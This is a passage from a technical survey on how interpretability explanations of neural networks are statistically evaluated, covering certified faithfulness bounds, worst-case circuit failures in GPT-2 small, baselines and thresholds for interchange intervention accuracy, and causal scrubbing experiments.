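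The correction keeps the estimate valid, but in Asiaee's tests neither rule for choosing interventions reduced the median number of runs needed. One task was to show that a poor simplification of an image network scored below 0.70. Over five trials, sampling straight from Π needed a median of 88 runs, compared with 118 for a rule that updated itself on past failures and 201 for a fixed rule that favoured influential units. The other task was to certify a good simplification at 0.90, which took medians of 1,217 runs with plain sampling, 3,800 with the updating rule and 1,708 with the fixed rule. Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying high scores. The updating rule did beat plain sampling in three of the five trials on the first task, but that simplification failed on about 45% of ordinary swaps, so failures were easy to find without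 it. A fair test would use failures that occur once in a thousand swaps, and might well give a different result.

### Certified scores for image networks and IOI circuits

Asiaee's main experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten MNIST digits with over 98% accuracy. Four methods simplified its second hidden layer from 512 units to 64, 128 or 256. Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least, random pruning chooses units at random, hard pruning sets units to zero, and "soft interventions" merge units with fitted linear formulas. Each test took two images, swapped each remaining unit's activation between them with probability p in the simplified network, made the corresponding swap in the full network, and compared the digits the two networks predicted.

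The table gives results for the versions that kept 256 units. The last two columns show how many runs it took to certify, at 95% confidence, that the score was at least 0.90 when p was 0.1.

| Method | Score, p = 0.5 | Score, p = 0.1 | Runs, betting | Runs, Hoeffding sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Soft interventions | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
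| Random pruning | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |

Hard pruning scored about 0.10, no better than guessing among ten digits.

Asiaee reports that betting reduced the number of swaps needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30. The saving is real, but the Hoeffding sequence is a weak baseline. An unpruned copy of the network, which cannot fail, also needs 889 swaps under the Hoeffding sequence and 64 under betting. The variance-based version was certified in 64 because none of those swaps failed. With a sample size fixed in advance, an exact one-sided binomial bound could have certified it after 29 swaps without a failure. Being able to check the results at any time therefore increases the number of swaps needed here by a factor of about two.

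A certificate at 0.90 is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A network with half its units deleted at random earned such a certificate in 249 runs. With p at 0.1, a swap changes only about 26 of the 256 units, and most such swaps probably leave the predicted digit unchanged, which makes agreement easy. With p at 0.5, about 128 units change, and none of the twelve simplified networks came near 0.90. The best fell from 0.990 to 0.689. Neither score is the true one, since they measure agreement at different values of p, but a paper that reported only 0.990 would give readers a very different impression from one that reported only 0.689.

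The measure of disagreement also affected the score, but only under the harsher swaps. Asiaee compared three measures on one simplified network. For p up to 0.2, the scores were between 0.94 and 0.99 and their intervals overlapped. At p = 0.5, counting wrong digits gave 0.674, a measure based on the full output probabilities gave 0.578, and the intervals no longer overlapped.

For comparing two explanations, Asiaee recommends running both on the same interventions and estimating the mean difference, since much of the variation then cancels. At p = 0.5 soft interventions disagreed with the full network about 3.3 percentage points less often than random pruning. The betting interval of ±1.6 points excludes zero and the Hoeffding interval of ±6.7 does not. (With many candidates, the experimenter must also correct for having picked the winner.)

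The second experiment concerned IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Each test ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's activations from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one came back, clipped to between 0 and 1. A circuit of three name mover heads recovered 0.964 on average, and a circuit of 13 heads recovered 0.972. The betting method certified both at 0.90, in 110 and 102 runs respectively. Even after 2,000 runs, with error bars of about ±0.005, their intervals still overlapped. A paired comparison might show that the 0.008 difference is real, but it would still be small. This is probably again because the name movers are close to the output. Restoring them restores the answer, and the ten other heads, which are supposed to work out which name to copy, add almost nothing to the score. More runs would narrow the intervals, but the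 score still could not distinguish a circuit that explains the whole task from one that explains only its last step.

Asiaee also tested whether the intervals are as reliable as the theory says, and they were on the one simplified MNIST network tested. The main text reports that betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% to 100% of runs, "at or above" the stated level. The appendix shows that the 93.0% is for intervals with a stated level of 90%, under a protocol that checked the result after every ten tests and stopped at the first chance to exclude a chosen value. Under the same protocol, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs, and the 99% intervals in 99.2%.

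None of these experiments involved a hypothesized algorithm with named variables. The simplified models were smaller networks, and the IOI scores measured the effect of restoring heads. The same statistics would apply to IIA without change, but Asiaee states that they only deal with estimation. They do not show whether the score measures the right thing.

In circuit research, the choice of intervention has had larger effects. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five language models for circuits that copy a repeated sequence. Such a search selects particular connections between components, but many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. This raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*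 (2026) held a set of candidate circuits fixed and changed only the intervention used to score them. This changed how often, and how badly, the faithfulness score misranked circuits relative to how well they behaved on new inputs. Even a narrow interval around any of these scores covers only the kind of intervention that produced the score.

### Rare and severe failures

A circuit can have a high mean score and still do terribly on a few inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) was an early systematic search for such inputs. It examined three published circuits. Two are in GPT-2 small: the IOI circuit and one that completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation (the "docstring" task).

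For each task they drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran all million combinations. In each run the components and connections outside the circuit carried values from the corrupted input. The researchers then compared the circuit's output probabilities C with the full model's probabilities M by their KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C)=\sum_v M(v)\log\frac{M(v)}{C(v)}$$

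where v runs over the possible next words or word pieces. It is zero when the two agree. If the model were certain of one name, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.34 would mean 0.5%.

This test was harsher than the one the circuits' discoverers had used, because the corrupted prompt could mention a different place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso justified the change by arguing that the published explanation of IOI uses neither. They also repeated the experiment with a million pairs matched as in the original work.

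| KL divergence | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any corrupted input: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Any corrupted input: worst pair | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched inputs: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched inputs: exceeded by 1 pair in 1,000 | 3.85 | 6.06 | 0.46 |
| Matched inputs: worst pair | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

In the harsher version, the averages for IOI and docstring are already poor enough to show a problem. The matched version is a better argument for looking beyond the mean, because the IOI circuit does fairly well on average there, yet its worst pair lies more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The inputs in the worst cases look harmless. In one, Stephen and Jacob have a lot of fun at the house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model favours "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit strongly favours "Jacob".

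The greater-than circuit held up best. Its worst cases in the harsher version paired a clean year ending in a high number such as 94, which has few correct completions, with a corrupted year ending in 01, for which nearly all completions are correct. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's.

For IOI, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The breakdown by object gives this some support. But four of the ten worst pairs in the main experiment involved a basketball, and the data contained only eight objects, so the evidence is stronger that the object in general matters than that romance does.

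The lists of worst cases also show the problem with sharing inputs across pairs. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs used the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to output "file" as its answer. Five of the ten worst IOI pairs shared one corrupted prompt. Because each input appears in 1,000 pairs, one unlucky draw can fill the list of worst cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso recognized that their million pairs were not independent and suggested treating them as 1,000 samples when calculating error bars.

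Independent samples can also be used to bound a high percentile instead of a mean. To get an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, one can draw 1,049 samples and take the sixth largest value. The bound fails only if fewer than six of the samples come from the top 1% of the distribution, which has a binomial probability of just under 5%. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a smaller margin takes 31,236 samples. No number of samples can bound the maximum, because a failure can always be too rare to appear in the sample. Worst-case definitions of approximate abstraction therefore need either an exhaustive test or a proof.

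The averages had hidden how poorly circuits match the model on prompts the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong one of the two names on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. On prompts the model got right, the original 26-head circuit made the same choice 99.5% of the time. On prompts the model got wrong, the circuit made the same choice only 15.2% of the time and otherwise chose the correct name. Because errors are rare, overall agreement is still about 98.8%. Circuits from three automated search methods showed the same pattern, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

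A random sample of 1,000 prompts would have contained about nine errors, too few to measure this. Zhang and colleagues instead kept all 884 errors and a random 10,000 of the correct prompts, then weighted the results back to their natural proportions. This is the same idea as Asiaee's importance weights, with the rare cases known in advance. Zhang and colleagues estimated the gap between the two agreement rates at 84.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 82.0 to 86.6.

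The circuits might do worse on the model's errors because those tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could flip. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers. Several gaps on other tasks shrank, but in IOI the circuits still did worse on the errors. The size of the gap again depends on the intervention. When the heads outside the circuit took values from another prompt instead of an average, the original circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, and its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

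Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 combinations of a head and a word position that the circuit had left out. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.4 points. To trace the cause, they took 137 newly reproduced errors and fed the added heads information from a prompt in which the object was a snack. In 107 cases, the answer switched back to the right name. So the object influences which name GPT-2 small chooses through heads outside the published circuit, much as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had suspected.

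Another way to handle rare failures is to replace sampling with proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits whose output provably stays within a stated distance of the full network's output on every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a given set of images. Such a proof rules out even rare failures inside the region. However, it holds only for one fixed set of replacement values outside the circuit, and the region has to be chosen beforehand. A region of slightly altered images also has no obvious equivalent for text changes such as replacing "drink" with "necklace" in a sentence.

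## How high an interchange accuracy must be

An IIA of 0.95 can be strong evidence for a hypothesized algorithm or almost none, depending on what a wrong alignment would have scored on the same interventions. That score is easy to calculate for the hierarchical equality task.

### What a useless alignment scores

Suppose a network solves the task perfectly, but the experimenter has aligned "left equality" with neurons that have no effect on the output. Copying their activations from a source input changes nothing, so the network gives its usual answer to the base input. The algorithm predicts that same answer whenever the left pairs of base and source are both equal or both unequal. If a share p of left pairs are equal, the useless alignment has an IIA of

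$$b = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When half the pairs are equal, b is 0.50. When nine in ten are equal, b is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The network and the alignment are the same in both cases, and only the intervention distribution differs.

A rescaled score takes this into account:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{IIA} - b}{1 - b}$$

R is 0 for the useless alignment and 1 for a perfect one. An IIA of 0.95 gives an R of 0.90 in the balanced case but only 0.72 when nine pairs in ten are equal. The scattered and one-sided networks from the section on approximate abstraction both had an IIA of 0.95, which gives an R of only 0.47. Their objects came from 20 kinds, so p was 0.05 and b was 0.905.

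Rescaling also widens the error bars. An uncertainty of ±0.02 in IIA becomes ±0.04 in R when b is 0.50, and ±0.11 when b is 0.82.

R still combines failures on swaps that should change the answer with failures on swaps that should not. When b is 0.82, about 18 of every 100 swaps should change the answer, and an IIA of 0.95 means that five of the 100 fail. If all five failures are among those 18, the network follows the algorithm on only 72% of the swaps that should change the answer. If the failures are spread evenly, it follows the algorithm on 95% of both kinds of swap. R is 0.72 in both cases, so it is better to report the two success rates separately and use R only when a single number is needed.

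A test needs swaps that should change the answer, to expose an alignment that copies too little, and swaps that should not, to expose one that copies too much. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, balances the two in a task about cities. The hypothesized algorithm stores a city's country, continent and language separately, so copying only the continent from one city to another should change the answer to a question about the continent but not to one about the language. Half of the base prompts ask about the copied attribute and half about another, so leaving the activations unchanged scores about 0.50. Copying the entire activation vector tends to change every attribute, so it fails on the prompts about another attribute. It scored between 0.53 and 0.62 at its best layer.

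When b is hard to derive, the experimenter can measure it. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) replaced their fitted directions with random ones and found that b was about 0.50 for two of their hypothesized algorithms and 0.60 for two others, on the same network and prompts.

### The network's own mistakes

Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. They prompted it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. Their main hypothesis was that the network checks the amount against the lower price, checks it against the upper price, and combines the results.

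That algorithm never makes a mistake, but Alpaca does. If Alpaca gets a base input wrong, it will probably also fail a swap that should leave the answer unchanged, even if it stores both checks as hypothesized. Wu and colleagues therefore treated task accuracy as a practical ceiling. The scale in their plots runs from the random-direction score at the bottom to 0.85 at the top.

IIA can exceed task accuracy because a swap can also correct an error. For the check on the lower price alone, the best IIA was 0.90, which is above the task accuracy. Alpaca's mistakes were probably not the main reason the two-check algorithm's IIA fell short of 1. When Wu and colleagues kept only inputs that Alpaca answered correctly, that algorithm's best IIA rose only from 0.86 to 0.88.

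Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding every pair in which the model gets the base or the source input wrong. A perfect score is then possible in principle, but the claim covers only inputs that the model handles correctly. This can exclude many inputs, since Gemma-2, one of their models, got only 65% of two-digit additions right. The circuits tested by Zhang and colleagues also matched their models worst on inputs that the models got wrong. The more ambitious remedy is an algorithm that also predicts the mistakes, which could reach an IIA of 1 even on a network that often fails the task.

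### Copying the whole state

Many of the scores below come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation of the activations until swaps along some of the rotated directions have the effects the algorithm predicts. Training can create part of the effect, so it helps to have a reference that involves no training. As a reference, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose copying the network's whole state at the same location.

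A swap can be measured by how far it moves the output towards the source's answer. To a first approximation, the effects of copying orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of copying all of it. If copying the whole state moves the output by 4 units and copying a learned direction moves it by 6, copying the rest must move it by about −2, away from the source's answer. The larger effect of the direction therefore does not show that it isolates the variable more cleanly. When states were copied just before the output, DAS with its usual training objective exceeded the whole-state copy on almost all of the tasks tested. Changing only the objective, so that it aimed at the network's own effect, removed most of the excess.

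IIA can hide this because it records only which answer the model gives. If copying the whole state already flips the answer on a pair, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score of 1.

The accuracy from swapping the whole state is a useful reference but not always a ceiling. In the tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz consider, the swap should produce the source's own answer. In the multiple-choice task in *MIB*, the hypothesized algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is second in the base question and fourth in the source question. Swapping only the position should make the network answer with the fourth letter of the base question. Swapping the whole state may bring along the source's letter instead, so if the hypothesis is right, swapping only the part that encodes the position should score higher. Averaged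 over layers, the whole-state swap scored between 0.44 and 0.49 for the position variable, while DAS scored 0.77 or 0.78.

### Rivals and arbitrary labels

Comparison with a rival algorithm is more demanding than comparison with a useless alignment. Wu and colleagues tested two rivals on Alpaca. One computes the midpoint of the two prices and measures the amount's distance from it, and the other passes the whole price range forward as a single item. Their best scores, 0.70 and 0.72, are not far below 0.86, but their baseline was 0.60, so they rescale to 0.25 and 0.30. The two-check algorithm rescales to 0.72 and the check on the lower price alone to 0.80.

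The margin between the hypothesized algorithm and a rival can also be tiny. In their 2023 paper on DAS, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, as in "taxi" and "car". The hypothesized algorithm, which stores whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the first word entails the second, reached an IIA of 1.00. A rival that stores only the identity of the first word reached 0.96. They then found that they could split the supposed entailment variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. They concluded that BERT was storing the words, not the relation between them, even though the hypothesized algorithm had scored perfectly. On hierarchical equality, by contrast, the rival that stores only x1 never got above 0.55.

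To test the method itself, an experimenter can run a control task, which involves training the same method to produce randomly assigned labels and subtracting the resulting score from the real one. If the method scores almost as well on random labels, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network. The CausalGym benchmark, whose results Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examine, scores methods this way. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports both a random-label control and a control with labels from outside the task.

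A random-label control is less useful when the labels are easy to memorize. Geiger and colleagues used one for probes in their 2021 study of BERT, but there were so few word pairs for quantifiers and negation that a probe could memorize the random labels. The real and control scores were therefore almost the same, more because the control was easy than because BERT lacked the information.

### What researchers have claimed from their scores

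The table shows the scores that have counted as evidence so far. The *MIB* rows give the range across models and variables for DAS at its best layer, and the comparison is a whole-state copy at its best layer.

| Study and task | Best IIA | Comparison | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, 2021: inference with quantifiers, BERT | None; size of the largest set of inputs without a failed swap | Much smaller sets in a weaker network | "partially realizes" the causal structure |
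| Geiger and colleagues, 2023: hierarchical equality | 1.00 | 0.55 for a rival | "truly implements" the algorithm |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2023: one-word inference, BERT | 1.00 | 0.96 for a rival | "perfect alignment" |
| Wu and colleagues: price range, Alpaca | 0.90 for one check, 0.86 for both | 0.70 and 0.72 for rivals | solves the task by "implementing" the algorithm |
| Mueller and colleagues: multiple choice, position of the answer | 0.84–1.00 | 0.68–0.99 | "strong evidence" |
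| Mueller and colleagues: attributes of cities | 0.64–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 | attributes "can be localized and disentangled" |
| Mueller and colleagues: carrying the one, Llama-3.1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | "only faint signs of success" |
| Mueller and colleagues: carrying the one, Gemma-2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | "at chance" |

The 2021 study used the most cautious wording. It also required its largest perfect set, drawn from 1,000 inputs, to contain at least one pair whose swap should change the answer. This rules out a location that the network ignores, but one such pair is a weak requirement for a large set.

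The 2023 DAS paper words its claim most strongly, but its scores come from the data used to fit the alignment and from the best of three runs. Wu and colleagues also report the best of three runs, and the best of many locations, but they tested whether the alignment carried over to new conditions. An alignment fitted with one price range scored 0.95 on another, and adding irrelevant text before the prompt lowered the best score only from 0.86 to 0.83. These results make the Alpaca claim more convincing than the 0.86 score alone would.

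The wording in *MIB* does not match the rescaled scores. DAS scored 0.67 for a city's country in Gemma-2 and 0.65 for the arithmetic carry in Llama-3.1. Doing nothing scores about 0.50 for cities but only about 0.25 for the carry, because half of the source inputs always changed the carry and the other half were random and changed it about half the time. The country score rescales to 0.34 and the carry score to 0.53. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless count the set of results that includes the country score as evidence of localization, and call the carry result a faint sign. The continent scores, which reach 0.85, support the positive verdict on cities better than the country score does.

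For IOI, *MIB* reports squared error instead of IIA, comparing the lead in logits that the algorithm predicts with the network's actual lead. Swapping the outputs of whole attention heads gave an error of 2.45 for one variable and 2.82 for the other. DAS lowered these to 2.20 and 2.08, but the results don't establish how small the error must be.

Later work has raised some of the benchmark's scores. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on an open competition in which one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama-3.1, the best score rose from 0.64 to 0.79 for a city's country and from 0.70 to 0.79 for its language, but stayed at 0.65 for the carried one in addition problems. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may have learned the variable instead of finding it in the network, so the higher scores are not necessarily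 better evidence.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reports a method that needs no correct answers for training, because it takes the expected answers from the network itself. With the same data and training budget, it did about as well on the benchmark as supervised alignment, the approach that DAS takes. Such a result still has to be compared with the score for doing nothing. If every swap in a test should leave the answer unchanged, doing nothing scores 100%, so a perfect score is no evidence that a method has found anything.

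### Turning a threshold into a test

Once a researcher has chosen a threshold t, the natural null hypothesis is that the true IIA is at or below it. The claim then has to earn its acceptance, which it does not when the null is mere chance agreement. For k successes in n independent swaps, the p-value, calculated as if the IIA were exactly t, is

$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, t^{\,j} (1-t)^{\,n-j}$$

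For the earlier result of 90 agreements in 100 swaps, the p-value against a threshold of 0.80 is about 0.006, so the experimenter can claim an IIA above 0.80. Against 0.85 the p-value is about 0.10. Against 0.90 it is 0.58, and an estimate that equals the threshold, as it does here, never passes the test.

With 200 swaps and a threshold of 0.90, the network needs at least 188 successes, or 94%, to pass at the 5% level. If its true IIA is 0.95, it will pass about 80% of the time. If its true IIA is 0.92, it will pass only about 18% of the time, even though it is above the threshold. Failing the test therefore does not show that the true IIA is below the threshold. To give a network at 0.92 an 80% chance of passing, the experimenter needs about 1,300 swaps.

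A threshold can also be set on the rescaled score and converted back:

$$t = b + R(1-b)$$

For R to exceed 0.80, IIA must exceed 0.90 when b is 0.50 and 0.964 when b is 0.82. With 200 swaps, the network needs 188 successes in the first case and 198 in the second. A stricter version tests the swaps that should change the answer separately from those that should not, and requires both groups to pass.

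The experimenter has to fix the threshold t before seeing the results, and test on swaps that were not used to fit the alignment. If she wants to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough, she can compute a confidence sequence and stop when its lower end passes t.

### Fixed cut-offs, cut-offs for a purpose, or no verdict

A fixed, field-wide cut-off would stop researchers from adjusting their standard to their results. It would also make words like "implements" mean roughly the same thing in different papers, which the table suggests they currently do not. But if the cut-off applied to raw IIA, researchers could meet it more easily by choosing an easy intervention distribution. On hierarchical equality, a useless alignment could reach 0.90 if objects were drawn from 20 kinds. Rescaling IIA prevents this, but the choice of cut-off is still arbitrary and can affect the conclusion. In the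 experiments by Pîslar and colleagues, a minimum of 1 separated hypotheses that all looked equally good at 0.8.

The only cut-off that comes from the theory is an interchange accuracy of 1. Wu and colleagues draw their strongest conclusion, that the algorithm correctly describes the network's causal structure, only when accuracy reaches that level. Even then, other algorithms may also describe it correctly. Few real networks will meet that standard, and a sample without failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

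Someone with a specific use in mind can derive a cut-off from it. Suppose a person uses the algorithm to predict the effect of a change inside the network. Running the network to check costs c, and acting on a wrong prediction costs L. Relying on the algorithm is cheaper on average when (1 − IIA) × L is less than c, which means when

$$\mathrm{IIA} > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a wrong prediction is 20 times as bad as having to run a check, the threshold is 0.95, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.999. A threshold set this way is much easier to defend than an arbitrary round number, as long as the tested swaps resemble the changes the person will make.

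The purpose also affects which score matters. Muratore and Mathis trained directions that could make a model give an answer chosen by the investigator, and succeeded on 94.8% of new requests. That is the relevant figure for someone who only wants to control the output, but someone who wants to know how the model arrives at its answers also needs to know whether the directions work through a pathway that the model normally uses. Purpose-based cut-offs are difficult to set because most researchers publish before anyone has a use for the result, and the consequences of an error differ between readers.

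That favours reporting the score without a verdict, together with its interval, the baseline, the task accuracy and the best rival, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. A small sample is another reason to withhold a verdict. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models answer causal questions, had 80 items and an uncertainty of about ±11 percentage points in its baseline accuracy. It therefore treats changes below about ten points as unresolved rather than as evidence of no change.

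The weakness of this approach is that papers usually also state a conclusion, such as "Alpaca implements this algorithm", which readers will remember longer than the score of 0.86. A researcher without a particular use in mind can instead report that the network and the algorithm agreed on 95% of swaps, and that a useless alignment would have agreed on 82%. If she prefers to write "implements", she should state the threshold she had in mind before she ran the test.

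## Causal scrubbing

In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes all the swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, all at once, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes one chosen swap and checks whether the network responds as the algorithm predicts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced causal scrubbing in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It wanted something like automated software testing for explanations of networks, since researchers had mostly relied on ad hoc checks and their own judgement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit.

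### The hypothesis and the permitted swaps

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a graph of the network's computation, usually ending in the loss; a smaller graph, called the interpretation, whose nodes are the algorithm's variables; and a correspondence that matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the network's graph. The researcher may redraw the network's graph in any way that leaves its outputs unchanged, for example by splitting an activation into a predicted value and a remainder.

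The correspondence is less detailed than the state map τ in the exact definition of abstraction because it does not specify how an activation encodes a variable's value. The researcher claims only that two inputs are interchangeable at a matched component if the component's variable has the same value on both. A matched component can therefore take its activation from any input that gives its variable the right value, and an unmatched component can take its activation from any input.

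Redwood prefers these random replacements to zeros or averages. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input. Setting the component to zero or its average can produce activations that the network never encounters, and it removes variation that later layers may depend on.

### The procedure

1. Draw a reference input at random and note its correct answer.
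2. Start at the network's output and list the components that feed into it.
3. For each matched component, draw a new input at random from those that give its variable the same value as the reference input does. Treat the new input as the reference for that component, and repeat from step 2 for the components that feed into it.
4. For unmatched components, use the activations from a random input. Unmatched components that feed into the same place share one random input.
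5. On reaching the network's input, stop and compute forwards to the output, using the activations collected on the way.
6. Compare the output with the correct answer for the original reference input, and average the loss over many repetitions.

Take the usual hypothesis for hierarchical equality, with one group of neurons for each equality. One run might look like this:

| Part of the run | Requirement | Input drawn |
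|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | (A, A, B, C), answer "false" |
| Left pair, for the left-equality neurons | left pair matches | (D, D, A, A) |
| Right pair, for the left-equality neurons | none | (B, C, C, A) |
| Right pair, for the right-equality neurons | right pair differs | (B, B, D, A) |
| Left pair, for the right-equality neurons | none | (C, A, B, B) |

The left-equality neurons run on (D, D, C, A) and the right-equality neurons on (C, A, D, A). No part of the network runs on the reference input, which supplies only the answer. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "false".

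A component that lies on several paths to the output gets separately drawn inputs on each path. This makes the test severe but slow, because in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### Loss recovered

Redwood puts the result on a scale with two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

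The model's loss is the loss of the unmodified network. In the standard version, the baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, so that outputs and answers are unrelated. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%.

As with IIA, the score for the same mistake depends on the inputs. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality perfectly, but a researcher's hypothesis omits the right equality. Scrubbing then runs the right-equality neurons on a random input. If nine pairs in ten match, the original and random right pairs either both match or both differ in 82% of runs, so the scrubbed network is wrong in the other 18%. Shuffling the answers gives an error rate of 2 × 0.82 × 0.18, or 29.5%. With error rate as the loss, the hypothesis recovers (29.5 − 18)/29.5, or 39%, of the loss. If half the pairs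 match, both error rates are 50% and the hypothesis recovers none of the loss.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and, reading from the right, never has more opening than closing ones. Earlier work had suggested that two attention heads check whether the counts are equal and a third, the "depth head", checks the second condition.

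The table shows the main hypotheses, each tested on 2,000 scrubbed inputs. The errors are standard errors.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| A: two heads check for equal counts, the depth head checks depth | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
| B: as A, but the two heads also check that the string opens with "(" | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
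| C: B, plus where the two heads get their information | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| D: B, plus a separate depth check at every position | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| E: as D, with a corrected measure of depth | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| C and E combined, with one further detail | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |

The researchers moved from hypothesis A to B after looking at strings such as ")(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but start with a closing one. The two heads treated these strings as unbalanced, so under hypothesis A the procedure sometimes fed evidence of imbalance into runs whose reference string was balanced. Adding the check on the first parenthesis halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The 88% figure alone would not have revealed the mistake. The researchers observed that causal scrubbing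 is poor at detecting when a hypothesis names a feature that is only correlated with the one the network uses.

Hypothesis D failed more visibly, with the loss on balanced strings rising to 3.61. It allows the depth head's input at each position to come from a different string, and a false sign of imbalance at any one of up to 40 positions can make the head mark the string as unbalanced. The researchers had assumed that a first-layer head, which computes the share of opening parentheses from each position onwards, ignores earlier positions, but it gives them some weight. Correcting the measure for this raised the score to 84%.

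The choice of baseline makes the scores look better than they are. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, which is 87% on Redwood's scale. The final hypothesis scores only 72%. A member of the team later acknowledged this and said the comparison should have been in the original report. In defence, he argued that the network is extremely confident, so scrubbing produces confident mistakes, and that a simple recalibration of the outputs would greatly reduce the loss from them. The accuracy figures give this argument some support, because the final hypothesis gets 82% of strings right, while always answering "unbalanced" gets 74%.

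### Induction in a small language model

If a text contains the tokens (words or pieces of words) A and B in sequence, and A appears again later, B is often a good prediction for the next token. Attention heads that make this prediction are called induction heads. On the standard account, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it. At the second A, the induction head attends to the position marked "preceded by A", which holds B, and copies B to the output.

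An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions and copies values from where they match, so this account makes three claims, one each about the query, the keys and the values. *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* (2022) tested them on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, using texts that ended in the kind of token for which induction tends to help. The untouched model had a loss of 0.160, and the baseline was the loss of 0.213 when the induction heads ran on a different text.

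| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1: other first-layer heads contribute through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2: queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3: as 2, with four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4: as 2, with three of those heads simplified in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
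| 5: as 4, with special cases for certain tokens in the keys | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The low score for queries suggested that the hypothesis was missing information about the current token. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so transform it in a predictable way. Hypothesis 1 included this transformation, and hypothesis 2 also allowed for matches on several tokens in a row. Some first-layer heads also attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Averaging their attention over other texts had wrongly removed this behaviour, so hypothesis 3 exempted these heads from the averaging.

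That gave the highest score, 91%, but the team was not satisfied, because leaving heads alone explains nothing about them. Hypothesis 4 instead claims that three of the heads act as if they attended only to the current token. It scored five points lower but is a better explanation. Hypothesis 5 recovered some of those points by including the fact that the head that marks previous tokens behaves differently around quotation marks, articles, full stops and the word "to".

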